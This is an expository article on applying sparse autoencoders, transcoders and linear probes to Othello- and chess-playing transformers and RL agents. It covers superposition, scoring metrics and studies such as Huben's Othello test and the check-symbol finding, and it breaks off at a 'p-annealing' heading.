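# Sparse Dictionary Methods on Game-Playing Networks and Reinforcement-Learning Agents

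## Sparse dictionaries, and why games are used to test them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another network. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few components from a large learned set, called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each component will mean one thing. Most of this work concerns language models, but a smaller literature applies the same tools to networks that play Othello, chess, Go, Sokoban, mazes and video games. A program that implements a game's rules can compute facts about any position, so researchers can check a component's supposed meaning against those facts.

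### Activations and superposition

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its result to a running vector called the residual stream. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between places in the input, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each place separately. The MLP's hidden units are called neurons. A convolutional network, a design from image processing, arranges its activations in parallel grids called channels, with one value per board square or image location.

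Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers in advance. A common working assumption, set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), is that properties of the input ("features") correspond to directions in the space of activations. If the features have values f₁, f₂, … and directions w₁, w₂, …, the activation vector is f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network that uses these extra directions stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This causes interference, because activity along one direction also produces a small signal along others that are not exactly at right angles to it. When features are sparse, meaning that each is seldom active, few are active together on any one input, and a nonlinear step can filter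 out much of the interference.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in very small networks. They trained a model to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were usually active, the model kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

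Superposition would explain why single neurons can be hard to interpret, because when a network has more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The same paper points out that polysemantic neurons can also have other causes. For example, a network with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each calling for a different next token, makes better predictions if the neuron fires on two of the features (a loss of about 0.7) than if it fires on one (about 0.8).

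Researchers now disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its classic examples. He estimates that, if each neuron's positive and negative sides are counted separately, roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report supporting measurements in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, but acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders.

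All of this evidence concerns MLP neurons. The residual stream differs because nothing in the architecture singles out its individual coordinates, so a feature has no particular reason to line up with one of them. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Therefore, when a game-playing network has neurons or channels, researchers need to compare a dictionary with them as a baseline before crediting it with an improvement.

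### The sparse autoencoder

Let x be an activation vector. The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder computes

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

and the decoder computes

x̂ = Df + b.

Each number in the vector f is the strength of one dictionary feature on this input. Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, scaled to length 1. Training determines E, D and the offsets b and c. The dictionary usually has many more features than the vector it describes has numbers. For example, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used 4,096 and 8,192 features for activations of 512 numbers.

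Training minimises a loss with two terms,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which encourages sparsity, and the constant λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and feature activity. Without the penalty, a large dictionary could reconstruct x in many ways, most of which would use many features at once.

Suppose, for example, that a dictionary has three directions in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to show three features sharing two dimensions. The rows of E are these same directions, and the offsets are zero. If d₁ stands for "there is a knight on f3" and a position activates only this feature, at strength 2, then x = (2, 0). The encoder multiplies x by each direction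 and gets 2, −1 and −1, the ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (2, 0). The reconstruction is perfect despite the shared dimensions. With λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.2, all of it from the penalty.

A strength of 1.95 would score slightly better, with an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.195, or 0.1975 in total. The L1 penalty pulls every active feature below its proper value, an effect called shrinkage.

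If the second feature is also active, at strength 1, then x = 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87). The encoder computes 1.5, 0 and −1.5 for the three features, so it understates the first and misses the second, with a squared error of 0.75. A different encoder could do better on this input but worse on others. If all three features are equally active, though, their directions cancel to (0, 0), the same vector as an empty input, and no method can tell the two apart. Dictionary methods therefore depend on sparsity, and they do badly when many features that share dimensions are active together, as may happen with a full chess board, which has up to 32 pieces on it.

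A popular variant drops the penalty and fixes the number of active features instead. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, kept only the k highest activations in the hidden layer and set the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied this "TopK" rule to language models, with plain reconstruction error as the main loss. The rule removes shrinkage (in the example above, k = 1 gives exactly 2) and lets researchers set the sparsity level directly instead of tuning λ. It also assigns the same number of features to every input, however simple or complex.

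Both variants can fail in ways that matter for games. Some features, called dead features, stop firing during training and never recover. Another failure is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should catch. Using one feature for a frequent combination, such as a knight on f3 with a pawn on e4, is sparser than using two, so the general "knight on f3" feature may fail to fire in some positions where that combination appears.

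### Transcoders, matrix factorisation and probes

An autoencoder describes what is present at one point in a network, but not how the next layer uses it. A transcoder approximates the computation itself. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) replaces an MLP layer with a wider, sparsely active one. The transcoder receives the MLP's input and is trained to match the MLP's output rather than reconstruct the input. Its loss is ‖x̂ − MLP(x)‖² plus the usual sparsity penalty, where x̂ is the transcoder's output.

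Transcoders make it easier to trace how features in one layer affect features in a later layer. The earlier feature's direct contribution to the later one is its current strength multiplied by a number that depends only on the weights, so researchers can calculate that number once for all inputs. The calculation treats the attention patterns as fixed, assumes that the later feature is already active, and describes the original network only as accurately as the transcoders reproduce the layers they replace. Researchers have since built sparse replacements for attention layers as well. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as accurate as autoencoders on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but Shi and colleagues cite a later release that found them less accurate across six layers of another model.

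Non-negative matrix factorisation is older and simpler. The researcher collects activations into a table with one row per position and one column per channel, then approximates it as the product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers. One holds a short list of parts, and the other holds the amount of each part in each position. If the parts are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the activation (2, 5, 3) is two of the first plus three of the second. Because no part can cancel another, the parts tend to look like pieces of the whole. The method needs activations that are never negative, such as those that follow a ReLU. It normally uses fewer parts than there are channels, whereas a sparse dictionary has more features than channels.

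To train a linear probe, a researcher picks a property, labels many positions by whether they have it, and fits a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the label. Because the probe is fitted to that one property, it usually detects it better than a dictionary does. A dictionary is trained without labels to reconstruct the activations. Its features are spread over everything in the activations, in proportion to how much each thing helps reconstruction, and the researcher finds out afterwards what they respond to. A dictionary can therefore reveal properties that nobody thought to look for, which a probe cannot do.

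A probe can succeed on a property that the network never uses, because even randomly initialised networks make many functions of their input linearly readable. It can also fail on a property that is present. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a single number stores two on-off features as f₁ − f₂. When both features are rare, a ReLU recovers them almost perfectly, but the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each.

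### The standard scores

Suppose 100 of 1,000 chess positions have a knight on f3, and a feature is active on 50 positions, 45 of which have the knight. The feature's precision as a knight detector is 45/50, or 0.90. Its recall, the share of positions with the knight on which it is active, is 45/100, or 0.45. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.90 × 0.45 / (0.90 + 0.45) = 0.60, and it is low if either is low. Feature strengths are continuous, so all three scores depend on the cut-off above which a feature counts as active. Karvonen and colleagues built two summary scores for whole dictionaries, coverage and board reconstruction, from these measures.

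AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher value than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the property is rare, AUROC can be high even though precision is low. With 10 true cases and 1,000 false ones, a feature that ranks every true case above 950 of the false ones has an AUROC of 0.95, but a cut-off that catches all 10 true cases also lets in 50 false ones, for a precision of 0.17.

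Two other scores need no labels. L0 is the average number of features active on an input. Loss recovered measures how well the network still works when the researcher replaces the activation x with its reconstruction x̂ mid-run. If H is the network's normal prediction loss, H₀ its loss with the activation set to zero and H* its loss with the reconstruction, the score is (H* − H₀)/(H − H₀). For example, if H = 1.0, H₀ = 6.0 and H* = 1.5, the score is 0.9.

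That 0.9 may be less impressive than it sounds. Setting an activation to zero severely degrades the performance of most networks, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. This objection came up in the discussion under Bushnaq (2024), *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually cut its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

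### Three kinds of game-playing network

Transcript models are language models trained only on lists of moves. Karvonen and colleagues studied two, each with eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. One was trained on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves, and the other on 16 million human chess games. The chess model produces a legal move 99.8% of the time. Neither model is ever shown the board, so it must work out where the pieces are from the list of moves. This makes it interesting to find even a fact as simple as "there is a knight on f3" represented inside the network.

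In Othello, two players take turns placing a disc on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap one or more straight lines of the opponent's discs, in any of eight directions, between the new disc and another of the player's own, and all the trapped discs change colour. A player with no such move passes, and when neither can move, the player with more discs wins.

Policy-value networks, such as the one in DeepMind's AlphaZero, take the position as input and output a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. A tree search uses both outputs to decide which continuations to explore. Piece placement is already in the input, so finding it inside the network proves little. The interesting properties are derived ones, such as threats, pins or plans. The engine's moves come from the network and the search together, but a dictionary describes only the network.

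The remaining group consists of policies trained by reinforcement learning to act in mazes, puzzles and video games. A policy maps what the agent observes, often an image, to an action, and training strengthens actions that lead to reward. AlphaZero's network also learns by reinforcement, from games against itself, but these smaller agents generally act without an external search. Useful properties to look for include the location of a goal and the route the agent is about to take. The simulator provides the goal's location directly, but researchers have to run the agent to see which route it takes, so the route label depends on the agent's behaviour as well as the rules.

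### What rules can and cannot settle

For ordinary text, nobody has a list of the features a good dictionary should contain. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of success, found none satisfactory, and instead used a mixture of manual inspection, reconstruction error, feature statistics and toy models. They could write independent tests for a few features, such as one that scores whether a string is in Arabic script, but they chose those features because the tests were easy to write, and a feature for text about fantasy games has no such test.

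The usual substitute measures can be badly misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from known features and found that three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real language models, they compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions were frozen at random values or held close to them. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of causal editing. Shi and colleagues note that other parts of these baselines were still trained, and that a stricter causal test on a known circuit does separate trained from frozen dictionaries. Even so, a high score on the usual measures is weak evidence that a dictionary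 has found real features.

Games are a middle ground between artificial data and text. The network has learned its own representations, and exact labels can be easily generated in any number. In chess, twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 yes-or-no properties. In Othello, two colours of disc give 128.

But a network may not represent everything that the rules make true of the board. If a dictionary lacks a feature for some property, the dictionary may have missed it or the network may never have encoded it. A linear probe helps to separate these cases, with the reservations given above. The network may also represent the position in different terms from the rulebook. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretable features typically track "my king" and "your king" rather than the white king and the black king, so a list of properties defined by colour would have marked good features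 as poor ones. Researchers also choose the list themselves, so a feature that matches nothing on it might be noise, or it might be a concept that strong players have never named.

Agreement with a label also doesn't show that the network uses the feature. An autoencoder learns only from activations, so its features could reflect patterns in the games that don't affect the network's choice of move. Testing whether the network uses a feature requires an intervention, in which researchers remove the feature's contribution from the activations (ablation) or add to it (steering), then check whether play changes as expected from the feature's proposed meaning.

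## Othello-GPT: the autoencoder that found 9 of 180 known features

In March 2024, Robert Huben reported in his newsletter *From AI to ZI* that he had tested a sparse autoencoder on a transformer trained on Othello transcripts. Linear probes could read 180 facts about individual squares from one layer's activations, but only nine of the features the autoencoder learned from the same activations detected such a fact accurately.

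### What the probes had established

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the original Othello-GPT and recovered the board from its activations with nonlinear probes. The first linear probes, which classified each square as black, white or empty, had error rates of 20% or more. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the squares as own, enemy or empty from the point of view of the player to move, and their linear probes reached high accuracy by layer 4. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) reduced the error to about 0.5% in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*.

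The probe directions also affect the network's predictions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) tested this on 1,000 positions in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. They added probe directions to the activations to change the board the network represents, for example by turning an own disc into an enemy disc or emptying a square. The network then predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board, with almost no errors, although the researchers chose the strength of the edit separately for each position. A dictionary that misses these directions therefore misses something that can control the network's output.

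### Huben's test

Huben trained his own copy of the network, with eight layers, a 512-dimensional residual stream and 25 million parameters, on 640,000 games. Its error rate in predicting legal moves was 5%, compared with 0.01% for the original. He then fitted probes at layer 6, leaving out the first and last few moves of each game. The probes misclassified about 10% of squares.

Huben compared probes with dictionary features by AUROC. Each probe gives a square three scores, a, b and c, one for each possible state. Huben used a − (b + c)/2 to detect the first state and the matching formulas for the other two, which gave 64 × 3 = 192 detectors. All scored above 0.9 except the 12 for the four central squares, which are occupied throughout the game. He used the other 180 as the list of known facts and 0.9 as the pass mark for dictionary features.

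The autoencoder had 1,024 features and tied weights, so the encoder detected features with the same directions the decoder used to rebuild the activation (E is the transpose of D). Huben trained it with an L1 penalty for four passes over 100,000 games. Its reconstruction left 17% of the variance unexplained. On average, about 122 features were active per input, which Huben thought was sparse enough because even an ideal dictionary of single-square features would need 64 active at once, one for each square.

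Nine features passed, and all nine detected whether a particular square was empty. This is easy to compute because a square outside the centre stays empty until someone plays on it. Detecting a disc's owner requires keeping track of flips. The best feature for ownership scored 0.86, on a corner, where discs never flip, and the best away from the corners scored 0.83. Several of the features that looked like legal-move detectors turned out to be empty-square detectors, which do well on legality because a move is legal only on an empty square.

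Huben retrained the autoencoder ten times with different random seeds to see which facts were easiest to find. Accurate detectors kept appearing for the corners and for the inner ring, the 12 squares around the four central ones. Only the corner detectors could tell a player's own discs from enemy discs. Huben suggested that inner-ring squares stand out because players can use them from the start and because they affect which other moves are legal, but he didn't test this.

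One feature that failed as a detector of any single square still had a clear meaning. It fired strongly when F2, F3, F4, F5 and F6 were all white, and more weakly when the neighbouring line from E2 to E6 was white. No probe had been trained to look for lines. Huben found Othello boards hard to interpret by eye and left the vast majority of the features unexamined, so the number of similar features is unknown.

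### The layer, the network and the training

Readers of the report questioned almost every choice in it, and the choice of layer proved to matter most. Huben repeated the experiment on other layers and found up to 30 accurate detectors in layer 3. Untying the encoder and decoder weights helped a little more, and he raised the reported total to 33 of 180. This total is slightly too high because he counted two features for the same fact as two successes, as *Research Report: Alternative sparsity methods for sparse autoencoders with OthelloGPT* (Quaisley, 2024) noted. Even by this count, more than 80% of the facts were missing, including nearly all those about the middle ring.

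Probe accuracy does not show the same decline in later layers. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, probed the original Othello-GPT and read the contents of squares with 99.4% accuracy after the sixth layer and about as well after the seventh and eighth. A reader of Huben's report proposed one possible explanation, that the last layers mainly compute which moves are legal. The contents of single squares would then still be readable but would make up a smaller part of the activation, so an autoencoder would be less likely to give them features of their own.

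Huben's network was also much weaker than the original, so its board representation might have been unusually messy. The available evidence, though informal, goes against this explanation. A group that included Andy Arditi had already trained autoencoders of several sizes, with several penalties, on layer 6 of the original network, and reported extremely similar results in the discussion, without giving figures. Another reader, also using the original network, found single-square features to be rare in later layers and more common in the middle ones, where some lay outside the inner ring. *Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks* (Girit and Rezaei, 2023), an earlier student project, found many features of the original network uninterpretable. But when one feature at layer 4 was active, the next move was in one small area at the bottom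 of the board 90% of the time.

The objection that the autoencoder was undertrained is harder to dismiss. One reader thought it needed 10 or even 100 times as much data. Quaisley kept Huben's network and amount of data but tried different ways of enforcing sparsity at layer 3, then counted the distinct facts each autoencoder detected. The ordinary L1 penalty found 29. A plain TopK rule found 34, and a "leaky" version, which shrinks the weaker activations instead of deleting them, found 45. Methods with lower reconstruction error did not consistently find more facts. One left 7.7% of the variance unexplained and found 21, while another left 18.5% unexplained and found 43. Quaisley chose the settings partly by guesswork and regarded the results as leads for further study, but they suggest that a lower reconstruction error would not by itself have fixed Huben's low count.

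Cao and colleagues later trained dictionaries on 300 million activations from the original network, about 14 times as many as Huben used, and gave them eight times as many features. They measured coverage, which takes the F1 score of the best single feature for each fact and averages over the facts. The best dictionaries scored about 0.5, but the way the scoring code averages caps the score at 0.667, so this is equivalent to an average F1 of about 0.75. Even with the extra training, single features still fell well short of the probes.

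Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, addressed undertraining on a smaller, 6×6 board. Zhang trained the dictionaries directly to preserve the network's predictions, and accuracy on legal moves stayed between 99.3% and 99.6%, compared with 99.62% for the untouched network. Zhang then searched for simple rules about the game that would predict when each residual-stream feature was active. Rules matched 35.8% of the features almost perfectly in the first layer but only 6.8% in the last. Because the dictionaries lost so little accuracy, Zhang attributes the unexplained features to the network's own representations rather than to poor training. This argument holds for information the network needs to choose legal moves, but this kind of training doesn't require a dictionary to keep board information that the predictions don't use.

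### Why sparsity favours combinations

Joseph Bloom, another participant in the discussion, argued that the autoencoder might be doing exactly what it was trained to do. Even if a network represents each square separately, a sparsity penalty can favour features for groups of squares, as it does in feature absorption.

Suppose the network represents "F2 is white", "F3 is white" and so on up to F6 with five mutually perpendicular directions of length 1, all active at strength 1. A dictionary with one feature per square has an L1 penalty of 5. The sum of the five directions has length √5, or about 2.24, so a single feature pointing along that sum reconstructs the activation exactly with a penalty of 2.24. Under a TopK rule, the combined feature counts as one active feature instead of five. A dictionary is too small to hold every combination, so training will favour the common ones. Lines of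 one colour are common in Othello because every move creates one.

Such features score far below Huben's pass mark, an AUROC of 0.9. Suppose F4 is white in 400 of 1,000 positions, and the whole line from F2 to F6 is white in 20 of those. As a detector of "F4 is white", the line feature never raises a false alarm, but it is inactive in the other 380 positions where F4 is white, so they tie with the 600 where it isn't. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 0.05 + 0.95/2 = 0.525, barely above chance. A feature with no false alarms has to be active in 80% of the true cases to reach 0.9.

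Bloom predicted from this that small groups of features would together classify squares well. Later results support the prediction. Karvonen and colleagues combined all the features that indicated some fact about the board with high precision, and recovered Othello boards with an F1 of 0.95, while coverage by single features was only 0.52. When Cao and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs at similar sparsity, the combined score ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, so some dictionaries recover the board poorly even when their features are combined.

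We can't tell from these scores whether the sparsity penalty creates the combinations or the network already stores them. Quaisley leaned towards the second explanation, suggesting that the network might represent the board partly in lines because Othello's rules produce so many lines of one colour. When Quaisley removed the penalty, the number of accurate detectors fell from 29 to one, so the penalty can't just be an obstacle to finding single squares.

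Lee and colleagues showed that the 192 probe directions can be rebuilt from shared parts, with 52 numbers describing each square and two describing each colour or empty state. A probe built this way is still about 99% accurate and uses 58% as many parameters as the ordinary one. They ask whether some dictionary features might reflect interactions between such parts, though they do not claim that the network itself builds the board this way. If the network does, "F4 is own" is not one of its basic units, and the list of 180 facts poorly describes what a dictionary should contain.

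Bloom made the similar but more general point that an autoencoder should not necessarily isolate everything a probe can read. Huben replied that this possibility was what interested him. A network might contain one representation that people understand and another that they don't, and an autoencoder might produce plenty of interpretable features while missing the representation people were looking for. The success of combined features only partly addresses his concern, because Karvonen and colleagues used labelled games to work out which features signalled which facts, and someone searching a network for an unknown fact has no such labels.

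### A study with the opposite verdict

In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained their own Othello-GPT of the same size and concluded that autoencoders give more insight than linear probes. They trained autoencoders with ten random seeds. From each one, they took the top 50 features with an AUROC above 0.7 for the state of some square, and mapped the squares these features detected. The maps highlighted corners and edges in layer 1, and also the centre in layers 2 and 4. For the probes, they counted the MLP neurons in each layer whose weights roughly aligned with the probe for a player's own disc. The resulting maps were more scattered, which they took as a sign that the autoencoders had separated the network's features more cleanly.

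They also looked for stability, a property that earlier probes had not covered. A disc is stable if it can't be flipped for the rest of the game. Their program labelled squares in 104,000 positions, counting a disc as stable if it was in a corner, on an edge next to a stable disc, or in the interior with stable discs on all eight sides. Some features predicted these labels well, especially in layers 2 to 4, with AUROCs of up to 0.95.

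The highest stability scores may come from features that only detect a disc in a corner. Any disc in a corner is stable, so such a feature will score well there. It will also do fairly well along the adjoining edges, because the labelling rule works outwards from the corners. The published scores fit this explanation. One layer-2 feature scores 0.95 for a corner, then 0.91, 0.89, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.85 for the next five squares along the edge. The rule also ignores colour, so it labels a black disc beside a white corner disc as stable even though White may be able to flip it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their stability features may really be combinations of corner and edge features. The pattern also varied between the two seeds they tested. In the second, two of the five most frequent features still predicted stability in layer 8.

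The two studies largely agree on where the detectors are, since Huben's seeds also favoured the corners and squares near the centre. They reach opposite verdicts because they measure different things. Huben counted how many facts on a list had an accurate detector, so every missing fact counted against the autoencoder. Du and colleagues looked for a clear pattern among the best features, so missing facts did not affect their result. They also used a lower cut-off, an AUROC of 0.7, which a feature with no false alarms reaches by catching 40% of the true cases, while Huben required 80%.

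The comparison with probes also differs. The scattered maps describe neurons that resemble the probe directions, so they are weak evidence of how well the probes read the board. The probes in Du and colleagues' study read it well, and their accuracy rose from layer to layer. The study did not train a probe on stability, so its results do not show that an autoencoder detects stability better than a probe would. Each of a dictionary's top 50 features could have a clear place on the board even if the dictionary lacked an accurate detector for most of Huben's 180 facts.

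## Scoring dictionaries against the rules of chess and Othello

Researchers can avoid conflicts like the one between Huben and Du's group by using common scores. Karvonen and colleagues proposed two scores that work the same way for any dictionary. They tried them on more than 500 autoencoders for each game, chess and Othello, and used the scores to compare training methods, including a new one called p-annealing.

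### The list of facts

Both scores start from a list of board-state properties. Each property is a function g that returns 1 if some fact is true of a board and 0 if it isn't. The main lists are the 768 piece positions in chess and the 128 disc positions in Othello.

Karvonen and colleagues added a second chess list, of strategy properties, based on their own knowledge of the game and earlier probing work on AlphaZero. It covers which squares the opponent threatens, which squares the player to move can legally reach, and 12 facts about the position as a whole. Some of these facts are simple, such as whether the player to move still has a queen or is in check, meaning that the opponent is attacking their king. Others take more calculation, such as whether there is a fork, where one piece attacks two or more enemy pieces at once, or a pin, where a piece can't move without exposing its own king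 to capture. They wrote no strategy list for Othello because the Othello network learned from random legal moves.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

Both scores first convert each feature's strength to "on" or "off". A feature counts as on when its strength exceeds a fraction t of the highest value it reaches across the dataset. If that maximum is 10 and t = 0.2, the feature is on when its strength exceeds 2. Karvonen and colleagues tried t from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the best value was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

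Coverage averages the F1 score of the best single feature for each fact:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g max_{i,t} F1(φ_{i,t}, g).

G is the list of properties, |G| is its length, and φ_{i,t} indicates whether feature i is on at threshold t. A dictionary scores 1 only if every property has a feature that is on exactly when the property holds. The printed formula allows a different threshold for each property. According to Cao and colleagues, the released code applies one threshold to the whole dictionary. This can lower the score but cannot raise it.

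Board reconstruction measures how much of the board the features reveal together. The researcher first takes 1,000 games and finds, for each property, every feature that predicts it with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 different games, the prediction for property g is then

P_g(x) = 1 if any feature with precision ≥ 0.95 for g is on, and 0 otherwise.

Together, these predictions form a complete board. The researcher compares the predicted board with the real one using F1, then averages the scores over all positions. One feature can indicate several facts, such as a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4.

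Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 300 positions, and three features each fire on a different 100 of them and nowhere else. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × (1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 0.5. Coverage counts only the best single feature, so it is 0.5 for this fact. But all three features pass the precision test, and one of them fires whenever the knight is on f3, so board reconstruction recovers the fact perfectly.

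Karvonen and colleagues found many features that indicated with high precision a configuration such as "white pawn on e4, white knight on f3". They say this is why reconstruction is much higher than coverage for piece positions.

A feature can also score well on coverage but add nothing to reconstruction. For example, a feature with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.94 has an excellent F1 of 0.97, but it fails the precision test. False positives can accumulate when features overlap. If ten features all fire on the same 95 true cases and each adds five false ones of its own, every feature has a precision of 0.95, but their combined precision is 95/145, or 0.66.

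### Trained networks, untrained networks and probes

Karvonen and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream after the sixth of the network's eight layers. For comparison, they trained linear probes on the same activations. They also trained autoencoders on a network with the same design but random weights, to see how well a dictionary could score without any learned knowledge of the game. The best results for piece and disc positions were as follows.

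| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The large difference between the first two rows shows that the dictionaries picked up something the networks had learned. The probes recover nearly the whole board from the activations, so the missing 0.15 in chess reconstruction is information that the network has but the dictionary's high-precision features do not capture.

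The Othello coverage figures are probably too low. The scoring code divides by 192 properties when only 128 can score, which caps coverage at 0.667. Cao and colleagues left their own results uncorrected to keep them comparable with the published ones, which implies that the published 0.52 has the same cap. If so, the average F1 over the 128 properties is about 0.78, and the gap between coverage and reconstruction in Othello is about 0.17 instead of 0.43. The probes' 0.99 exceeds the cap, so it must come from a different calculation.

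Untrained networks score above zero on coverage, partly because some facts are common. A feature that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of positions where the fact is true. Its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), or 0.52 for a fact that is true in 35% of positions. An Othello square holds a disc of a given colour far more often than a chess square holds a given piece, which may be why the untrained Othello network has the higher coverage. Board reconstruction largely avoids this problem, because an always-on feature fails the precision test unless the fact is true in at least 95% of positions.

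### Strategy features

Karvonen and colleagues inspected some features by hand. One fires when a rook directly threatens another piece, and another fires on moves that answer a diagonal check by creating a pin. Both fire regardless of where the pieces stand and which piece is threatened or pinned. They are more abstract than "there is a knight on f3" because no single square or piece defines them.

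The dictionaries did very well on some properties in the strategy list and poorly on others. Readers need the untrained network's scores to interpret these results.

| Property | Probe | Coverage, trained | Coverage, untrained | Reconstruction, trained | Reconstruction, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| En passant capture available | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
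| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Squares under threat | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Squares legal to move to | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

En passant is a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after the opponent's pawn advances two squares. It is rare and depends on the last move, so a coverage of 0.90, compared with 0.06 for the untrained network, is strong evidence of a learned feature. The 0.96 for having a queen is much weaker evidence, because the untrained network scores 0.93. Players tend to lose their queens late in the game, so a feature that responds to the length of the transcript can predict it quite well. For "can give check", the trained dictionary's coverage is only 0.02 above the untrained one's,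 although its reconstruction score is clearly higher.

The low score for pins is compatible with the pin detector because that feature responds to one way of creating a pin, while the property on the list is true whenever any pin is on the board. Such a feature can be precise and still miss most pins. The probe scores only 0.67 on this property, so the network may not represent pins in general, at least not linearly. Karvonen and colleagues draw the same tentative conclusion about the six properties for which the probe scored below 0.95, and say that further experiments are needed to find out whether the network represents them at all.

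The paper's breakdown by property also gives lower best scores for piece positions (0.41 and 0.67) than the headline results (0.48 and 0.85), and the paper does not explain the difference. Small differences between scores in the two tables therefore mean little.

### A perfect score for check

The perfect score for check may come from the notation the chess network reads, which puts a "+" after any move that gives check. A feature could detect check by responding to this symbol, without representing which piece attacks the king.

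Kutasov and Steinberg, in *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, tested this on 30 features that had scored as perfect check detectors. Many were more specific than "in check", firing, for example, only when the attacker was a bishop or only when the attack came from one direction. When they deleted the "+" from the transcript, which left the move and the board unchanged, the 30 features almost never fired.

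The network still had some information about check. The share of its moves that were legal fell from about 100% to 60%, but Kutasov and Steinberg would have expected a larger fall if it had chosen moves as though there were no check. In a separate test, when they cut transcripts off just before a "+", the network predicted the symbol about 97% of the time. It can therefore detect check from the moves alone, but the dictionary features with perfect scores depend on the written symbol.

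These features affect the network's output. When Kutasov and Steinberg set all 30 to 30% of their maximum strength, the network became more likely to start its next move with "K", the letter for a king move, which is a common response to check. The edit also raised the probability of characters that can't occur at that point in the notation, which suggests that some features have other functions too.

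Kutasov and Steinberg warn that bugs may remain in this five-day project. A transcript with a missing "+" is also unlike anything in the network's training data, so the unfamiliar notation may explain some of the fall in legal moves. Even so, the experiment exposes a problem that comparison with an untrained network doesn't. The untrained network's coverage for check was 0.13, which made check look like something only a trained network could represent, but training can teach a network to read the "+" as well as to track the board.

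### p-annealing

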